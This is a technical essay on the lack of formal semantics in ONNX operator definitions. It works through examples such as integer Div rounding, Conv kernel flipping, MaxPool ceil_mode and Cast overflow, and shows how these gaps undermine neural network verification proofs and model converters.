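# Formal semantics for ONNX and other machine-learning operator formats, and what underspecified operators do to verification

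## What a model file says and what a proof about it needs

Neural network verification tries to prove properties of trained neural networks, for instance that no small change to an image will alter the label a classifier gives it. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input in a stated set. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, mostly read the network from a model file rather than examining it inside the software that trained it. In this field the file is nearly always in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open standard that stores a network as a graph of named building blocks, called operators, along with the numbers learned in training.

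An operator name such as Div or MaxPool stands for a function, and a proof about the file depends on exactly which function that is. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition that specifies the function for every operator. Developers of verifiers must therefore choose a meaning for each operator, as must developers of runtimes, the programs that execute the file in a product. If their choices differ, a correct proof may not apply to the network the product runs.

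### The ONNX graph

The ONNX specification covers the format of the graph, the data types and the built-in operators. A graph is a list of nodes. Each node calls one operator and names its inputs and outputs, and two nodes are connected when an output name of one is an input name of the other. Every node must come after the nodes it depends on, so the graph cannot contain cycles. The connections carry tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. The specification treats a tensor as a list of values paired with a shape. For example, a vector of length three has shape [3], and a single number has the empty shape [].

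A model file stores some values directly, as initializers or attributes. Initializers are constant tensors, usually the trained weights. Attributes are settings of a single node. For example, the matrix-multiplication operator Gemm has an attribute that controls whether it transposes its first input.

ONNX introduces the format with a linear regression, which takes two operators. With small numbers filled in, the graph looks like this:

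```
input        x : float[1,2]
initializer  a : float[2,1] = [[2], [-1]]
initializer  c : float[1]   = [0.5]

r = MatMul(x, a)
y = Add(r, c)

output       y : float[1,1]
```

The model computes y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. Even in a model this simple, Add does more than addition, because its inputs have the shapes [1,1] and [1] and it has to stretch the second to fit the first, by a rule known as broadcasting.

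The file gives the names of operators such as MatMul and Add and a version number for the operator set, or opset. It contains no code for them, so the reader of the file is supposed to look up their definitions. Each node uses the newest definition of its operator at or below the file's opset number. ONNX revised Add in opsets 6, 7, 13 and 14, so a file with opset 12 uses version 7 of Add and a file with opset 15 uses version 14. Opset numbers rise quickly. ONNX 1.20 came with opset 25, and ONNX's *API Reference* already shows opset 28. New opsets should not change what old files mean, since the specification forbids any change to the semantics of an operator once ONNX has published it as stable.

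The ONNX specification briefly describes an inference model as a stateless function that, apart from random-number operators, should give the same output for the same input. This description does not determine which function the model computes. ONNX defines some operators by expanding them into a graph of simpler ones, which comes close to a formal definition, but the expansion ends in primitive operators that are described only in words. A runtime may also replace the expansion with its own optimised code. At the graph level, an initializer with the same name as a graph input is only a default value, which a runtime may or may not let the caller override. If a verifier treats such a tensor as a constant, its proof does not cover calls that override it.

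ONNX also publishes a reference implementation, a slow Python runtime whose purpose is to clarify what the operators mean.

### From the training framework to the runtime

A network is usually first defined in a training framework such as PyTorch. An exporter then translates it into an ONNX file, choosing for each layer the ONNX operators that seem to match. Verifiers and runtimes import this file separately. A verifier's importer converts it into the verifier's internal representation, while a runtime may interpret the graph node by node, generate C code from it or map it onto special hardware. ONNX is deliberately designed not to favour any of these execution methods.

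*TorchLean* (2026), which describes a system for defining networks inside a proof assistant, notes that most tools in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, read exported ONNX files and interpret the operators outside the training framework. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes f for the original network and f\* for its ONNX translation, and observes that there is no translation from f\* back to f. Most publications in the field prove something about f\* and tacitly assume that it holds of f. The paper calls the difference between f and f\* the implementation gap, and describes the conversion as largely manual and unverified.

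### Queries, semantics and soundness

A verification query has a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

that is, whether every input that satisfies P leads to an output that satisfies Q. It either finds a counterexample, an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails, or establishes that there is none. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its queries has as P that an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and as Q that the advice is not "clear of conflict". For the two-operator network above, P could be that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and Q that y ≤ 3. The proof takes one line: 2x₁ is at most 2, −x₂ is at most 0, and the total is at most 2.5.

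That line relies on unstated meanings for MatMul and Add. To make such assumptions explicit, computer scientists write ⟦m⟧ for the mathematical function that a model m denotes, and call the map ⟦·⟧ from models to functions a semantics. A verifier is sound with respect to ⟦·⟧ if, whenever it reports a query about m as proved, ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(⟦m⟧(x)) is true.

A verifier is sound only with respect to a particular semantics. Many verifiers treat an ONNX model as a function on the real numbers, while runtimes compute in floating point, the finite-precision arithmetic of ordinary processors. In Roy and colleagues' terms, these verifiers replace the true semantic function with one of their own, and they may be sound with respect to that function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that soundness for the idealised network does not imply soundness for the deployed network, and treats verifying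 each as a separate problem.

When a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by feeding it to the runtime and looking at the output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) did this with the known counterexamples for networks it had translated from ONNX into C. A proof can't be checked this way because it covers more inputs than anyone can run. Wrong readings of an operator are therefore most likely to survive in proofs, which are the results people want to rely on.

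### One file, several functions

ONNX's Div operator, which divides one tensor by another, shows how a model file can have more than one meaning. Integer division needs a rounding rule because a quotient such as −7/2 = −3.5 can be rounded down to −4 or truncated to −3. An earlier form of the page for *Div*, version 14, permitted integer inputs but gave no rounding rule. In *Integer division discrepancy*, the GitHub user HudsonGraeme ran a single-node model on ONNX's own reference implementation and on ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime. The model divided 8, −8, 7 and −7 by −3, 3, −2 and 2 respectively. The reference implementation returned −3, −3, −4 and −4, while ONNX Runtime returned −2, −2, −3 and −3, which the page also allowed.

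In general, suppose that the definition of each operator permits a set of functions. Choosing one permitted function for every node and composing them along the graph gives one possible meaning of the file. Let M be the set of all the meanings obtainable in this way. If every definition is exact, M has a single member. If k nodes each allow two readings, M can have as many as 2ᵏ members. The verifier works with one member, f_V, and proves

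∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f_V(x)).

The runtime computes another member, f_R, and what the user needs is

∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f_R(x)).

The second line does not follow from the first just because both functions belong to M. Take a model that divides an integer x by 2, let P be −7 ≤ x ≤ −1, and let Q be y < 0. If the verifier follows ONNX's reference implementation, f_V rounds down, so every negative input gives a negative output and the proof succeeds. A runtime that truncates returns 0 for x = −1, so the property is false of the running program even though the proof contains no mistake.

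The result carries over only under some further condition, and there are three natural candidates.

One remedy is to shrink M to a single function, so that f_V and f_R have to coincide. ONNX has since done this for integer division. Release 1.21 includes a fix that makes Div truncate, which Fehlner (2026), in *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, describes as resolving "a long-standing ambiguity". The release also specifies what LpNormalization does with 0/0 and whether NonMaxSuppression, which discards overlapping boxes in object detection, compares the overlap with its threshold strictly. This remedy works only if programs conform to the clarified text, and an old copy of the reference implementation still rounds down. Under ONNX's versioning rules, clarifying an ambiguity to match prevailing practice is not a breaking change and needs no new version number. The truncation rule now appears on ONNX's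 *Div* page under versions 6, 7, 13 and 14. An unchanged file from 2024 with opset 14 is therefore now assigned one function where the standard used to allow two. A record of what a proof was about needs to include the release of the documentation as well as the opset.

Another is to leave M as it is and prove the property for all of it:

∀f ∈ M. ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

In the division example this fails for y < 0 and succeeds for y ≤ 0. With this approach, the choice of runtime does not matter as long as the runtime stays within M, even if it does not compute one fixed function. Cordeiro and colleagues cite reports that software running on graphics processors may switch between several algorithms for the same convolution, with slightly different results. However, somebody has to write M down, and M will not cover an ambiguity that nobody has noticed. Some properties that hold for the actual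 runtime also become unprovable, because they fail under a reading that no one uses.

The remaining option is to prove Q with a margin. Suppose that ‖f_V(x) − f_R(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x that satisfies P, and that the verifier proves that Q holds at f_V(x) and at every point within ε of it. Then Q holds at f_R(x). Rounding down and truncation differ by at most 1. If P is narrowed to −7 ≤ x ≤ −3, rounding down gives at most −2, so truncation gives at most −1, and y < 0 holds under both readings. For x = −2 the argument fails although both readings return −1, so the margin is sufficient but not necessary. Unlike the other two approaches, this one still works when a bug in the runtime puts f_R outside M, because the bound applies to what the runtime actually computes. But the bound must hold for the output of the whole network, and if a later layer multiplies the quotient by 100, a discrepancy of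 1 becomes 100.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) use a condition of the same form for accuracy instead of proof. If the trained model stays within R − ε of the correct answers, and the implementation stays within ε of the trained model, then by the triangle inequality the implementation stays within R of the correct answers. They check both distances on a finite dataset, which is enough to carry over a measured accuracy, but a statement about all inputs needs a proved bound on the distance between the implementation and the trained model.

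### What it would mean for a converter to be correct

Exporters and importers are both converters, programs that turn a model in a format A into a model in a format B. For a converter c the obvious correctness theorem is

⟦c(m)⟧_B = ⟦m⟧_A for every model m that c accepts.

The right side is the function that A assigns to the original, and the left side is the function that B assigns to the translation. If either format has no semantics, its side denotes nothing, and there is no statement to prove. Roy and colleagues describe a similar problem in the verification toolchain. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which people write queries about ONNX files, had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove the correctness of the tools that generate queries, the programs that simplify them, or the verifiers that read them. The lack of semantics also hindered proof certificates, which let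 a small independent program check a verifier's answer.

Someone proving correctness can fill the gap by writing a semantics for B. This is legitimate and often the only option, but the theorem is then about that person's reading of B. For example, a framework's integer division might round down, and an exporter might map it to the ONNX operator Div. The exporter is provably correct for this operation under a semantics in which Div also rounds down. If Div truncates instead, the exporter is provably wrong and would have to add nodes that correct the result for negative quotients. Before ONNX 1.21, the standard did not determine which semantics was right, so either proof was possible. Since 1.21, only the semantics in which Div truncates describes ONNX, so the same exporter code is now incorrect.

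Two theorems also don't compose if they rely on different interpretations of an operator. Suppose one team proves an exporter correct under the assumption that integer Div rounds down, and another proves a runtime's importer correct under the assumption that it truncates. Both theorems can be true, yet the deployed network can still produce different results from the trained network because the two proofs use different semantics for the same ONNX file.

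When a format deliberately allows a model to mean any of several functions, the sensible theorem to prove is that every function B permits for c(m) is one that A permits for m. Computer scientists call this refinement. Like equality, it needs a semantics for each format, but one that assigns each model a set of functions instead of a single function.

Without a theorem of either sort, a translation leaves a gap in the proof even if it happens to be correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* translates ONNX networks from VNN-COMP into C with onnx2c, and lists as a major downside that the known verdicts on those networks lose any guarantee of soundness.

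### Four levels of precision

M has only one member if the definition specifies enough detail. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail, SL0 to SL3, each including the one before it.

SL0 is ordinary mathematics over the real numbers or the integers. At this level 127 + 1 is 128, and the two-operator network is the formula 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The old gap in Div existed even at SL0, since rounding down and truncating are different functions on the integers.

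SL1 adds machine numbers. An 8-bit signed integer runs from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 does not fit, and an SL1 description has to specify the result. Common choices are to wrap around to −128 or to stay at 127.

SL2 fixes the order of the elementary operations and the approximations used for functions such as exp and tanh, which software usually computes with polynomials. Order matters because floating-point addition is not associative. In 32-bit arithmetic, with inputs x₁ = 50,000,000 and x₂ = 100,000,000, the two-operator network's MatMul gives 0, and adding 0.5 gives 0.5. A runtime that merges the two nodes might instead start from 0.5 and add the products one at a time. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the 0.5 is lost to rounding in the first addition and the answer is 0.

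SL3 maps the operations onto hardware. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes x × y + z and rounds once at the end, while separate multiply and add instructions round twice. In decimal arithmetic with two significant digits, computing 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 in separate steps gives 0, because 1.21 rounds to 1.2 before the subtraction. The fused instruction gives 0.01. A compiler can cause similar effects by moving an intermediate result from a high-precision register into memory, where it loses digits. Two programs that match at SL3 produce outputs that are equal bit for bit.

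The upper levels often affect only the last few digits of a result, which a small margin would absorb, but this is not safe to assume in general. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks with hidden triggers that respond to features of the execution environment, and whose deployed behaviour could differ arbitrarily from that of the full-precision model.

A network running in its training framework on a particular machine has a definite behaviour at SL3. Exporting it can remove the upper levels, and whoever writes the runtime or code generator then makes new choices to replace them. How much the exported file keeps depends on the format. Valot and colleagues judge that ONNX falls short of SL1 because it records each tensor's number type but not what an operation does when its result is outside that type's range. They judge that it reaches even SL0 only "more or less", since the definitions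 of some core operators lack critical details.

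## How ONNX documents convolution, pooling and addition

Convolution is the main operation in most image-recognition networks. It slides a small array of weights, called the kernel or filter, along the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. ONNX's definition of the operator, Conv, begins, "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output." Cordeiro and colleagues, who read the definition in September 2024, complained that it gives this single sentence instead of a mathematical specification. They added that the descriptions of Conv, MaxPool and Add refer readers to the numerical libraries NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for further details.

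The main complaint still holds, since ONNX's *Conv* gives the same one-sentence summary for versions 1, 11 and 22 of the operator. Version 22 is the newest, so it also applies to files with opset 28. The criticism about outside libraries is correct for MaxPool and Add, whose pages name them, but the Conv text names none. This omission makes the Conv documentation less useful, because readers of the other two pages at least know where to look next.

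### Two readings of one kernel

Most of the Conv page concerns shapes and attributes. An image input has the shape N × C × H × W, where N is the number of images, C the number of channels (such as red, green and blue), H the height and W the width. Attributes set the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step), the padding (how many positions to add at each edge), the dilation (how far apart the kernel's elements sit) and the number of groups into which the channels divide. The page gives no formula for the output values and doesn't specify what number fills the padding. It also gives no formula for the output's size when the padding is explicit. It describes the output dimensions as "functions of the kernel size, stride size, and pad lengths", which leaves out the input size and the dilation.

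An experienced reader can fill in most of this from habit, but the habits of two fields conflict. In mathematics, convolution reverses the kernel before sliding it. Deep-learning software normally doesn't, and the operation it performs is properly named cross-correlation, as the UXL Foundation's *Convolution* notes in the developer guide to oneDNN, a library of deep-learning operations. For a kernel w of length two and an input x without padding, the two readings are:

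```
without the flip   y[i] = w[0]·x[i] + w[1]·x[i+1]
with the flip      y[i] = w[1]·x[i] + w[0]·x[i+1]
```

Suppose the kernel is (1, −1) and the input is any four numbers within 0.1 of 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, which gives three outputs. If the kernel isn't flipped, each output is x[i] − x[i+1]. This is −1 when the input is exactly (1, 2, 3, 4), and each of the two terms can change it by up to 0.1, so every output lies in [−1.2, −0.8]. If the kernel is flipped, each output is x[i+1] − x[i] and lies in [0.8, 1.2]. A verifier that doesn't flip the kernel will therefore prove that every output is at most 0, even though this is false for every permitted input in a runtime that flips it.

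A safety margin would not fix this proof, because the outputs under the two readings can differ by as much as 2.4, while the property holds by a margin of only 0.8. The property cannot be proved under both readings. About all that can be proved under both is that each output's absolute value lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

The six examples on the Conv page, which also serve as test cases, don't show whether the kernel should be flipped. They all use a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, which is the same backwards as forwards, so a runtime that flips the kernel passes all six. The examples do show that padded positions contribute nothing to the output. One input contains the numbers 0 to 24 in rows of five, and with padding the top left output is 12, which is 0 + 1 + 5 + 6. No example tests multiple channels, multiple groups, a non-default dilation or a bias. The only example of automatic padding uses the mode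 SAME_LOWER, which puts any odd leftover position at the beginning of the axis. That example adds two positions per axis, one at each end, so SAME_UPPER would give the same answer.

If a runtime flipped kernels, someone would probably notice quickly, because the image classifiers it ran would stop working. The flip illustrates the gap in the standard well, but is unlikely to happen by accident. The gap is a practical problem for anyone who wants to prove a theorem about Conv. They need a formula, and because the standard doesn't give one, they have to rely on common practice.

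### A formula for comparison

The specification of oneDNN shows how little it takes to close this gap. The UXL Foundation's *Convolution and Deconvolution* defines the two-dimensional case as

dst(n, oc, oh, ow) = bias(oc) + Σ src(n, ic, oh·SH + kh − PH, ow·SW + kw − PW) · weights(oc, ic, kh, kw),

where the sum runs over all input channels ic, kernel rows kh and kernel columns kw. The other letters stand for the image n, the output channel oc, the output position (oh, ow), the strides SH and SW, and the padding PH and PW at the top and left. The row index in src grows with kh, so the kernel is not reversed. A flipped version would have KH − 1 − kh in place of kh, with KH the height of the kernel. A further line sets src to zero outside the image, and another gives the output height as ⌊(IH − KH + PH_L + PH_R)/SH⌋ + 1, where IH is the input height and PH_L and PH_R are the padding at the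 top and bottom. Applied to the kernel (1, −1), this definition leaves only the interval [−1.2, −0.8].

A reader can still misapply this formula. Its extension to dilated kernels uses a dilation of 0 for a kernel with no gaps, while PyTorch and TensorFlow use 1, as the developer guide warns. A companion page in the same specification, the UXL Foundation's *Convolution* for computation graphs, also uses 1, and it prints the sum with row and column indices that only the first page defines. ONNX's default is 1, which its Conv examples show leaves no gaps. If a tool passed ONNX's 1 unchanged to the oneDNN primitive, the kernel (1, −1) would span three positions and compute x[i] − x[i+2], which gives two outputs near −2 instead of three near −1.

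The formula also does not specify the order of the additions, which affects rounding (discussed two sections later). Cordeiro and colleagues mention a working group that intends to write a stricter profile of ONNX for safety-related systems. That group, SONNX, has since produced definitions much like oneDNN's.

### A pooling window with nothing in it

Pooling shrinks a tensor by replacing each window of values with a single number, which for MaxPool is the largest. Here the documentation is more precise. ONNX's *MaxPool* gives the output length along each axis as

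(L + P − D·(K − 1) − 1)/S + 1,

where L is the input length, P the total padding, D the dilation, K the window length and S the stride. The result is rounded down by default, and up if the attribute ceil_mode is on. The page links to PyTorch's documentation for explicit padding and to TensorFlow's for automatic padding.

With L = 4, K = 1, S = 2, D = 1 and no padding, the formula gives 2.5, which ceil_mode rounds up to 3. The three windows start at positions 0, 2 and 4. The input ends at position 3, so the last window is empty and has no maximum. PyTorch discards any window that starts past the left padding and the input, so it returns two outputs.

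ONNX dealt with this in version 22 by adding the sentence "Sliding windows that would start in the right padded region are ignored." The formula is unchanged and still gives 3, so a reader has to correct the result. Taken literally, the new sentence doesn't quite cover the example, which has no padding and therefore no padded region. A test on the same page covers the case without padding. It applies a 1 × 1 window with stride 2 to a 2 × 2 input with ceil_mode on, and the expected output is a single number, although the formula gives a 2 × 2 output. The description of the output still ends with "Floor value of the dimension is used", which is wrong whenever ceil_mode is on.

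Files with opsets 12 to 21 use version 12 of MaxPool, whose text lacks the added sentence. If the sentence is a change, ONNX's versioning rules confine it to the new version, and those older files still have three outputs. If it only clarifies what ONNX always meant, they have two and the older text is defective. I expect most tool developers to assume it is a clarification, but nothing in the two texts settles the question. ONNX has reworded version 12 before. An older copy of ONNX's *MaxPool* has an algebraically equivalent formula but lacks the link to PyTorch.

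The link is unreliable as a definition because PyTorch changes too. Until 2020, PyTorch's pooling code could place a window entirely outside the input. PyTorch's *Fix max_pool2d with ceil_mode bug* corrected this but broke compatibility. A later change to the exporter, PyTorch's *[ONNX] Disable ONNX ceil_mode and count_include_pad to aligntorch ceil_mode results*, records that PyTorch's average pooling doesn't follow the equation in the library's own documentation. Anyone who looks up the definition there has to choose between the equation and the code. Intel's inference toolkit OpenVINO avoids the choice by offering both conventions under different names. According to OpenVINO's *Shape Calculation Rules for Pooling Operators*, the rounding type "ceil_torch" removes a last window that would start in the padding.

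Window placement also affects values. When the last window was incomplete, ONNX Runtime used to divide its sum by the full window size. For the input (1, 2, 3) with window 2 and stride 2, the last window contains only the 3, so its average came out as 1.5. Around January 2025, ONNX Runtime's *Align AvgPool ceil_mode on last value to torch* changed the result to match PyTorch's, which is 3 in this example. The change applies only to version 19 and later of the average pooling operator.

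The MaxPool page also has no rule for ties, and the revisions have not added one. The operator can return the position of each maximum as a second output, and some networks later use these positions to put values back in place. If a window contains (5, 5), the maximum is 5, but its position could be either of the two. The worked examples that return positions contain no ties.

### Addition and its borrowed rule

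Add is the best defined of the three. ONNX's *Add* describes elementwise addition with "Numpy-style" broadcasting, and a separate page sets out the rule. If one tensor has fewer dimensions, the rule adds dimensions of length 1 to the front of its shape. Corresponding lengths must then be equal, or one must be 1, in which case the tensor with length 1 repeats its values along that dimension. In one of ONNX's examples, shapes (1, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 1, 1) combine to give (2, 3, 4, 5). According to the page, the rule is the same as NumPy's, and ONNX lists sixteen operators that rely on it, including Div and Mul. Over the real numbers, the description defines a single function, so the reference to NumPy does little harm.

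In versions 1 and 6, only the second tensor could stretch, and an attribute named axis determined where its shape lined up with the first tensor's. For example, adding (1, 2) to a 2 × 2 array of zeros with axis set to 0 gives the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) under the old rule, while NumPy's rule gives (1, 2) and (1, 2). The old text also contains the remark "1-dim expansion doesn't work yet", which reads more like a programmer's note than part of a standard. ONNX introduced the new rule as version 7, so files with opset 6 kept their meaning.

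Version 14 of Add accepts machine integers, including 8-bit ones, but its text has no rule for a sum that exceeds their range. The tests take their expected outputs from NumPy, where such sums wrap around, but they draw their inputs at random from 0 to 23. No sum exceeds 46, so a runtime that caps 8-bit sums at 127 passes the same tests as one that wraps around.

### Resize and Cast

Resize, which enlarges or shrinks an image, has the opposite problem to Conv, because it offers several exact formulas. To compute an output pixel, it first finds the matching point in the input. Frameworks do this differently, and ONNX includes several of their conventions as modes, some with names such as pytorch_half_pixel and tf_crop_and_resize. In the mode half_pixel, output position i corresponds to the input position (i + 0.5)/s − 0.5, where s is the scale. The mode pytorch_half_pixel is the same except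 when the output has length 1, where it uses position 0. Shrinking (1, 2, 3, 4) to one number by linear interpolation therefore gives 2.5 in half_pixel, from position 1.5, and 1 in pytorch_half_pixel.

Each mode is well defined, so the remaining risk is that an exporter picks the wrong one or a verifier supports only some of them. The output size can also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Resize multiplies the input length by the scale, stored as a 32-bit number, and rounds down. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.7 is slightly below 0.7, so for an input of length 10, the exact product is just under 7 and the output length is 6. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product rounds to exactly 7, so the output length is 7. The ONNX 1.22 release notes include a fix to the precision of this kind of calculation in shape inference, which works out tensor shapes before a model runs.

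Cast converts between number types. Its definition explicitly leaves the result undefined when a floating-point number lies outside the range of the target integer type. If 300 is converted to a signed 8-bit integer, a runtime might return 127, the nearest available value, or 44, the result of discarding the higher bits. Both conform, as would any other value. In the notation of the previous section, M contains a function for every choice a runtime could make.

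A gap in the specification is much easier for a verifier to handle when the documentation declares it, as it does for out-of-range values in Cast. The verifier can treat the gap as an extra obligation and prove that the number reaching Cast always stays in range. If it succeeds, the undefined case never arises and the choice of runtime doesn't matter. The documentation doesn't declare the gaps concerning Conv's kernel and Add's overflow, so a verifier's developer would first have to notice them.

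### Expansions, shapes and reference code

ONNX supplements its prose description of some operators with a function body, an expansion into simpler operators. Each operator's page records whether it has one, and for Conv, MaxPool and Add the entry is "False". All three are therefore primitives, so the most basic operators have the weakest descriptions.

An exact definition can also be wrong. Attention, which language models use to weigh the positions of a text against each other, has an expansion that computes a score for each position. A mask then sets the scores of forbidden positions to −∞ so that they get no weight. An optional cap replaces each score s by c·tanh(s/c), which keeps it between −c and c. If two positions both score 0, the second is forbidden and c = 2, then applying the cap before the mask gives the weights 1 and 0. If the mask comes first, the cap turns −∞ into −2, and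 the forbidden position gets about 12 percent of the weight. The release notes for ONNX 1.22 list a fix that moves the cap before the mask and, as a breaking change, a swap of two output modes to match the order of computation.

A proof about a model with capped attention that assumed the earlier order was correct, but for a function that ONNX no longer specifies. GroupNormalization, which rescales groups of channels, had a comparable fault. ONNX 1.18 deprecated the old version "due to an incorrect definition" and replaced it with a new one, so the change is visible in the version numbers.

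Shape formulas determine the number of outputs, and mistakes about them often cause an immediate failure. If a runtime returns three pooled values where the next layer needs two, the model usually won't run. But an operator that takes the maximum of all its inputs works with either number. Matching shapes also don't guarantee matching values, since both readings in the kernel example give three outputs.

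The Python reference implementation goes further, because it returns a definite value for any input it accepts. Running a single Conv node with the kernel (1, −1) would show in seconds whether Conv flips the kernel. ONNX Runtime developers used the reference implementation this way in February 2026, when they fixed a fault in average pooling, in a commit that SemanticDiff displays, and checked the result against it. The code had read the left padding where it needed the bottom padding. For a 2 × 2 input of ones, with a 2 × 2 window and padding only at the bottom and right, it returned 1 in the lower left corner instead of the correct 0.5.

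The reference code has two weaknesses as a definition. First, it has bugs. The release notes for ONNX 1.21 list a correction to CenterCropPad, which had compared a target size with the number of an axis instead of its length. The next release corrected Scan, ScatterElements and the handling of out-of-range results in QLinearMatMul, a matrix multiplication for low-precision numbers. In such cases everyone agrees that the code was wrong, so they must be judging it by some other definition. Second, running the code gives the result for only one input at a time. Proving a statement about all inputs would require formal reasoning about Python and NumPy, which have no official formal semantics either.

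### What the tests can settle

ONNX also publishes backend tests, small models with given inputs and expected outputs, so that developers can check their runtimes. The examples on the operator pages are among these tests. *Sionnx* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Alibaba, criticised the early collection for having only a few handwritten cases per operator and presented a generator to produce more. Users describe an operator in a small language that covers the types, numbers of dimensions and permitted ranges of its inputs and attributes. The generator then draws random cases, with an emphasis on boundaries such as dimensions of length 1, which trigger broadcasting. The language could not fully express the complicated constraints on ten operators, including Conv, so the researchers wrote those constraints into the generator's code.

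The description determines which inputs are valid, but the expected outputs must come from elsewhere. ONNX's developers computed them with NumPy, which took more than 60 lines for the recurrent operator LSTM. Cai and colleagues proposed calling an established framework instead. For DepthToSpace, which rearranges channels into blocks of pixels, one TensorFlow call replaced three NumPy steps. This saves work but makes TensorFlow's behaviour the standard for ONNX's operator. Cordeiro and colleagues later criticised the same dependence in the documentation.

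Passing the tests is voluntary, and few runtimes pass them all. On ONNX's backend scoreboard of 4 May 2026, ONNX Runtime 1.25.1 scored 85 percent, the compiler TVM 54 percent and the computer-vision library OpenCV 15 percent. Missing operators also lower a runtime's score, so these figures don't measure how often it computes the wrong function. ONNX Runtime supported 187 of the 201 operators counted.

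Good tests can rule out particular misreadings. One MaxPool test pads a 28 × 28 image of random positive and negative numbers by two positions on each side and uses a 3 × 3 window, so each corner window contains only one real value. A runtime that filled the padding with zeros would return 0 wherever that value was negative, and would almost certainly fail. But someone has to think of the misreading first. In mid-2026, ONNX Runtime's *[CUDA] Fix MaxPool wrong values/indices for dilation>1 with non-zero begin padding* repaired a fault that appeared only on Nvidia GPUs, and only when dilation was combined with padding at the start of an axis. Tests of dilation alone or padding alone would have passed. In its example, the first output was 1 on the GPU and 9 on the CPU.

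More tests do not remove the underlying difficulty. Given a function f on the real numbers and any finite list of test inputs t₁, …, tₙ, the function

g(x) = f(x) + (x − t₁)²·…·(x − tₙ)²

agrees with f on every test and differs from it everywhere else. Nobody would implement g, and a few well-chosen tests can distinguish between the readings that people actually have in mind. They work because of assumptions about what kind of function the operator is. If Conv without a bias is linear in the input and linear in the kernel, then its values for an input of length four and a kernel of length two follow from just eight tests, each with a single 1 in the input, a single 1 in the kernel and zeros elsewhere. But eight tests cover only one pair of shapes and one setting of the attributes, and the linearity itself has to come from a definition, which the Conv page does not provide.

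## Converters and importers that change a model's meaning

A gap in an operator's definition does harm only when somebody writes code that depends on it. For an ONNX file this happens at least twice, in the exporter that writes the file and in the importer that every verifier or runtime needs to read it. Exporters and importers also contain ordinary mistakes where the definition is clear. In both cases the user sees a converted model whose outputs differ from the original's.

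### From a Python program to a file

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024) divides an exporter's work into five stages, based on the converters for PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet.

The exporter first turns the model into a graph. PyTorch models are Python programs, so exporters commonly trace them, which means running the program on an example input and recording the operators it calls. Tracing can change the function before ONNX's definitions apply. Suppose a program returns x if the entries of x sum to a positive number, and −x otherwise. A trace on (1, 2) records only the first branch, so the exported model returns x for every input.

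Next, in node conversion, the exporter replaces each framework operator with ONNX nodes. The match is often not one to one. When PyTorch's torch.max runs along the rows of a matrix, it returns the largest value in each row and its position. The exporter writes this as two nodes, ReduceMax for the values and ArgMax for the positions. It then optimises the graph, for example by merging neighbouring nodes or deleting nodes whose outputs are unused, and writes the file. Finally, it may validate the result by checking the syntax and comparing the outputs with the original model's.

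Unclear definitions cause trouble mainly during node conversion. In the previous section's max-pooling example with ceil_mode on, PyTorch returns two outputs, but a reader of MaxPool version 12 could expect two or three. An exporter that copies the ceil_mode setting into the file assumes two, but the importer's developer interprets the definition separately and could choose three. The exporter can avoid the problem here by switching ceil_mode off, since the formula's 2.5 then rounds down to 2 under every reading. PyTorch's developers took a similar precaution for average pooling by disabling ONNX's ceil_mode in the exporter.

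Other gaps have no such workaround. MaxPool has no attribute that specifies which position to report when two maxima are equal. If a network uses those positions, the exporter cannot ensure that the runtime will choose the same one as the original model.

### Two hundred bug reports

To learn how converters fail in practice, Jajal and colleagues first surveyed 92 engineers recruited through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Thirty-nine used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with it, 32 had encountered some, most often crashes and differences in performance between the original and the converted model. Only 4 percent of the people contacted replied, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are.

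They then studied 200 closed GitHub issues, 100 each from the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. Node conversion accounted for 148 of the failures (74 percent). In 112 cases the converter crashed, and in 65, about a third of the reported failures, it produced a valid ONNX file that computed the wrong thing. Thirty of the 65 wrong models came from what they call type problems, a category that includes both mishandled operators and wrong number types. Errors in the converter's algorithms caused another 13, and wrong tensor shapes caused 11.

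The study has no category for bugs caused by unclear definitions. If one programmer misread ONNX's text and another understood it but set the wrong attribute, their bugs could end up in the same row of the table. The sample also includes only issues that led to a code change, so it would mostly exclude disagreements in which the developers replied that ONNX allows both results.

### The search for a cause

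The study then tested two explanations. One was that converters break when ONNX changes its operators. If so, failures should increase after large opset releases, but the correlation was weak (0.34), and the researchers rejected the hypothesis. Their data were rough because bug reports often omit the ONNX version, so they had to assign each issue to the latest release before it.

*Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) found that a compiler from SophGo misread Unsqueeze, Split and Gemm, and noted that ONNX had changed some definitions after version 13. Squeeze, which removes dimensions of length 1, shows how a changed definition can cause such a bug. In opset 13, ONNX moved the list of dimensions to remove from an attribute to an input. An importer that still looks for the attribute finds no list, and Squeeze without a list removes every dimension of length 1.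 If the file lists only the first dimension, a tensor of shape (1, 3, 1) should become (3, 1), but this importer produces (3).

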